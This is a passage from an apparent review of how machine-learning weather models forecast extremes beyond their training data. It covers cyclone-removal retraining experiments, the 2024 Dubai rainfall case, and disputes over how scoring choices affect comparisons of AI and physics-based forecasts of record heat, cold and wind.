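- the data without a random 25% of the states, chosen so that every strong cyclone remained;
- the data without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

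They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, and tested all 25 on the 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

Networks trained on all the data forecast the storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak, and removing data at random made no difference. The networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, they predicted some strengthening at first, but it slowed sharply near that threshold and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the crossing, they predicted the storm would weaken. Dreamer-type world models had drifted back to familiar states in a similar way.

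In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun and colleagues about the experiment. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. All 255 forecasts from networks trained without such cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster relying on them would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

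The usual scores didn't show the problem either. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms as well as the others did.

This is strong evidence that the missing storms caused the failure. The random removal shows that a smaller data set was not the cause, and the networks trained on all the data show that the same architecture and algorithm can forecast such storms. Sun and colleagues also checked a physical explanation. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the forces roughly satisfy

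g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V,

where V is the speed of the wind circling the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both groups of networks violated this balance. A failure to learn the balance therefore can't explain why only one group missed the strongest storms.

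### Low pressure elsewhere, and cyclones in other oceans

The reduced data still included pressures below 988 hPa, which are common in the middle-latitude storms that the team had left in. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. In the tropics, wind speed rises steadily as pressure falls, while in the middle latitudes very low pressure often occurs with light winds. The reduced data therefore covered low pressure on its own but lacked the combinations of low pressure and other conditions that occur in a strong tropical cyclone.

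Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed forecasts less than removing them from all oceans. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening for all the Western Pacific test storms, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better on Atlantic storms than networks trained without any strong cyclones. The withheld storms closely resemble storms in the remaining data, whereas the withheld basins of attraction in the Duffing experiments had no such close counterparts.

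A network could have learned separate rules for each ocean, because the training data contain indirect clues to location, such as the terrain. The results suggest that FourCastNet learned something more general. They don't show how much of the remaining error comes from differences between oceans, because removing the Western Pacific storms also removed about half of all the strong cyclones.

The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme. The team chose FourCastNet partly because newer models need much more computing power to train; training each FourCastNet network took about a week on four graphics processors. They expect other models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. The test also required a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, so it provides little evidence about storms just beyond the training range.

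### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm brought floods to Dubai. In ERA5, average rainfall across a 100-kilometre square around the city reached 60 millimetres over 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres between 1979 and 2020. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined forecasts of the storm from three models trained on data from that period. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres, but FuXi predicted only about 25.

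The authors propose that the models made these forecasts through translocation, which means learning from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind in other places, rather than by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training years. The authors therefore call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan, and use global gray swan for an event stronger than any similar one anywhere in the training data.

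The storm also combined familiar values in an unfamiliar way. The southerly wind and the humidity each had precedents near Dubai, but in combination they meant that the wind carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north.

To test for translocation, the team trained GraphCast further on ten years of altered data. They capped the rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in storms of the same kind outside the Dubai area and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly over 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

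This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of missing data, because capping the rainfall taught the model, falsely, that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres, whereas removing the storms would have left it without examples of their rainfall. Training GraphCast from scratch without these storms would be a more direct test, but the team considered it too expensive.

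Similar events in the training data don't guarantee a good forecast. The team picked the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this kind between 2020 and 2023, each of which brought 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 millimetres, but its five-day forecasts for the five events peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres.

Smoothing is part of the cause. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. The usual loss functions make this worse because they count a slightly misplaced band of rain as two errors, one where the model put the rain and one where the rain actually fell. Smoothing probably explains much of FuXi's underestimate for Dubai. One day ahead, FuXi predicted 44 millimetres, well above the local maximum in its training data, so the lack of a local precedent did not prevent a high forecast.

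### Record heat, cold and wind

The results of case studies depend on which cases are chosen, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected every record they could find in two test years for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

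One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records. Their forecasts for heat records were too cool, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

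Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. A physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a historical record, but the AI forecasts behaved as if they had a soft upper limit near the highest value in the training data for each location.

### How the choice of score changes the winner

Three studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, mainly because the AI models in the comparison each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, or something close to it. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than the most extreme of them.

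Suppose a location's record high is 40 °C. On each of ten days, the available information makes 36 °C and 42 °C equally likely, and each occurs on five of the days. The table compares four ways of using this information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower numbers are better in every column.

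| Forecast for each day | Mean squared error on the five record days | Mean squared error on all ten days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42 °C | 0 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 36 °C or 42 °C, chosen by coin toss | 18 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Always 39 °C, the average | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 50% chance of each | – | – | 0.25 |

On the record days alone, the forecaster who predicts a record every time does best. False alarms are not penalised when only extreme events are scored, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Over all ten days, forecasting the average gives half the squared error of always predicting a record, although it never predicts one. The probability forecast has the best Brier score because it is the only one that expresses what the forecaster knows.

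Selecting days by how hot they turned out can also produce the growing error that Zhang and colleagues observed. Suppose the average forecast is 39 °C and the outcomes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, this forecast is too low by 2.3 °C on average, and on days hotter than 42 °C, by 3.9 °C. These errors arise even though the forecast is as good as a single number can be and has no upper limit. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *Beyond the record*.

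Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) add in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES is a single physical scenario, so it doesn't shrink towards the average. This can explain at most part of its success on records, because in the table a scenario chosen at random does worse than the average even on the record days, and this holds for any distribution of outcomes. To beat the average on those days, HRES must either have better information than the AI models or predict extremes more often than its information justifies.

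The second explanation has good support. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted hits, misses and false alarms for 2022. The lead author of the record study also co-wrote this paper. The table shows the paper's results for heat records, with all lead times combined.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per actual record |
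|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but about two thirds of the records it forecast never happened. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES came first, as it had in the earlier study. It did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times when they used a squared error that is weighted towards extremes and also counts false alarms. This score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. Most of the difference in scores came from how readily each model forecast records based on that information.

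An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities in the same way before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The conversion used the same data as the evaluation, so the scores measure what the forecasts could achieve after an ideal correction.

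The dispute is not fully settled for models that give a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the forecaster's dilemma, so they repeated their comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, whether or not the record was then broken. HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the temperature rankings for 2020 could reverse when they measured errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state of its own forecasts, instead of ERA5. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the observed records whichever reference they used.

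### Probabilistic models on records

A fairer comparison uses models that each produce many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, and so can give the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these AI models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For records three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

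On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier. But the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed temperature.

Some of the difference arises because the physics-based ensemble's members are too much alike, which is a known fault. A simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, as low as the AI models', but its Brier score remained worse than theirs.

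The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two AI models did not consistently outperform the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5. They outperformed it when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less than against the operational analysis.

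Wessel and colleagues took their records from 1979–2017, whereas the training data of WeatherNext 2 ran to 2021. Some of these records may therefore have been broken already in data the model learned from. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on heat, cold and wind, using a score that extends the Brier score to every value beyond the record. For heat it is

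∫ᵣ^∞ (P(z) − o(z))² dz,

where r is the record, P(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature above z, and o(z) is 1 if the temperature went above z and 0 if it didn't. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18% to 34% better on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 10% for heat and between 9% and 17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind at every lead time, while GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse.

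They then moved the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the record, based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. The AI models' two-day advantage on heat grew to between 55% and 62%. But only 28 cases of such heat occurred, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times too many. Three of the four AI models scored worse than the ensemble on those 28 cases and came out ahead because they raised fewer false alarms. There were 203 cases of such extreme cold, and all four AI models scored better than the ensemble on them. The evidence that these models can predict values far beyond the local record is therefore much stronger for cold than for heat.

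### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

Cyclone forecasts show that a model can predict one part of an extreme event well and another badly. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, the type of model behind WeatherNext 2, on the cyclones of 2025. They scored each ensemble by how densely its predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position. FGN scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, and the operational GenCast did so on 78%.

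The AI models FGN and GenCast both underestimated the storms' peak winds, but they had learned how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis.

A cyclone's track depends mainly on the surrounding winds, which are not rare. This helps explain why even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks well. Peak winds depend on the storm's core, which is small compared with the 28-kilometre grid. ERA5 makes these winds too weak, so a model can reproduce its training data perfectly and still underestimate them. Adding more storms recorded in the same way would not fix this, because their values would also be wrong.

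Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* by changing what the model learns to predict. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, trains on the usual atmospheric data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which includes expert estimates of wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, its intensity forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution US hurricane model. Its average track error five days ahead was 230 kilometres in 2023–2024, compared with 370 kilometres for ECMWF's ensemble.

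WeatherNext Cyclones starts from data on the same coarse grid as earlier AI models, so coarse input can't be the main reason those models forecast winds that are too weak. It also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It scored 0.5 on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, while other leading models scored just under 0.3. Physics-based models are still useful, because at long lead times the average of several established models predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones did alone.

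These results are consistent with the removal experiment, because the cyclone database includes the strongest storms of past decades and so gave WeatherNext Cyclones many examples of what it had to predict.

### Whether a local record is new to a global model

A record is a value not seen before in one place and month, but a global model trains on data from every place and month. A temperature that breaks the April record in Paris may be normal there in June, or in Seville in April. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Good forecasts of local records are therefore weak evidence that a model generalises to conditions its training data did not cover.

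Whether data from other regions help a model depends on the dynamics of the weather as well as on the values. Training on cyclones in other oceans prepared FourCastNet for tropical cyclones, but training on deep lows in the middle latitudes did not. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representation may place similar storms from different regions close together. The Dubai storm would then be an extrapolation in local rainfall but an interpolation in the model's representation. They describe this as speculation, though it fits the finding that distance in a learned representation predicts the accuracy of image networks better than the convex hull does.

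A test of extrapolation therefore needs events unlike any in the whole training set. Researchers can wait for such events, which gives them few cases, or they can remove all similar events from the training set and retrain the model, as in the FourCastNet experiment. None of the October studies did this with a probabilistic model, so they don't show whether probabilistic training would have helped the networks that had never seen a strong cyclone.

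Importance weighting can't help with storms that never occur in the training data, so Sun and colleagues suggest simulating stronger storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training set. The difficulty is placing an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere without teaching the model something unphysical.
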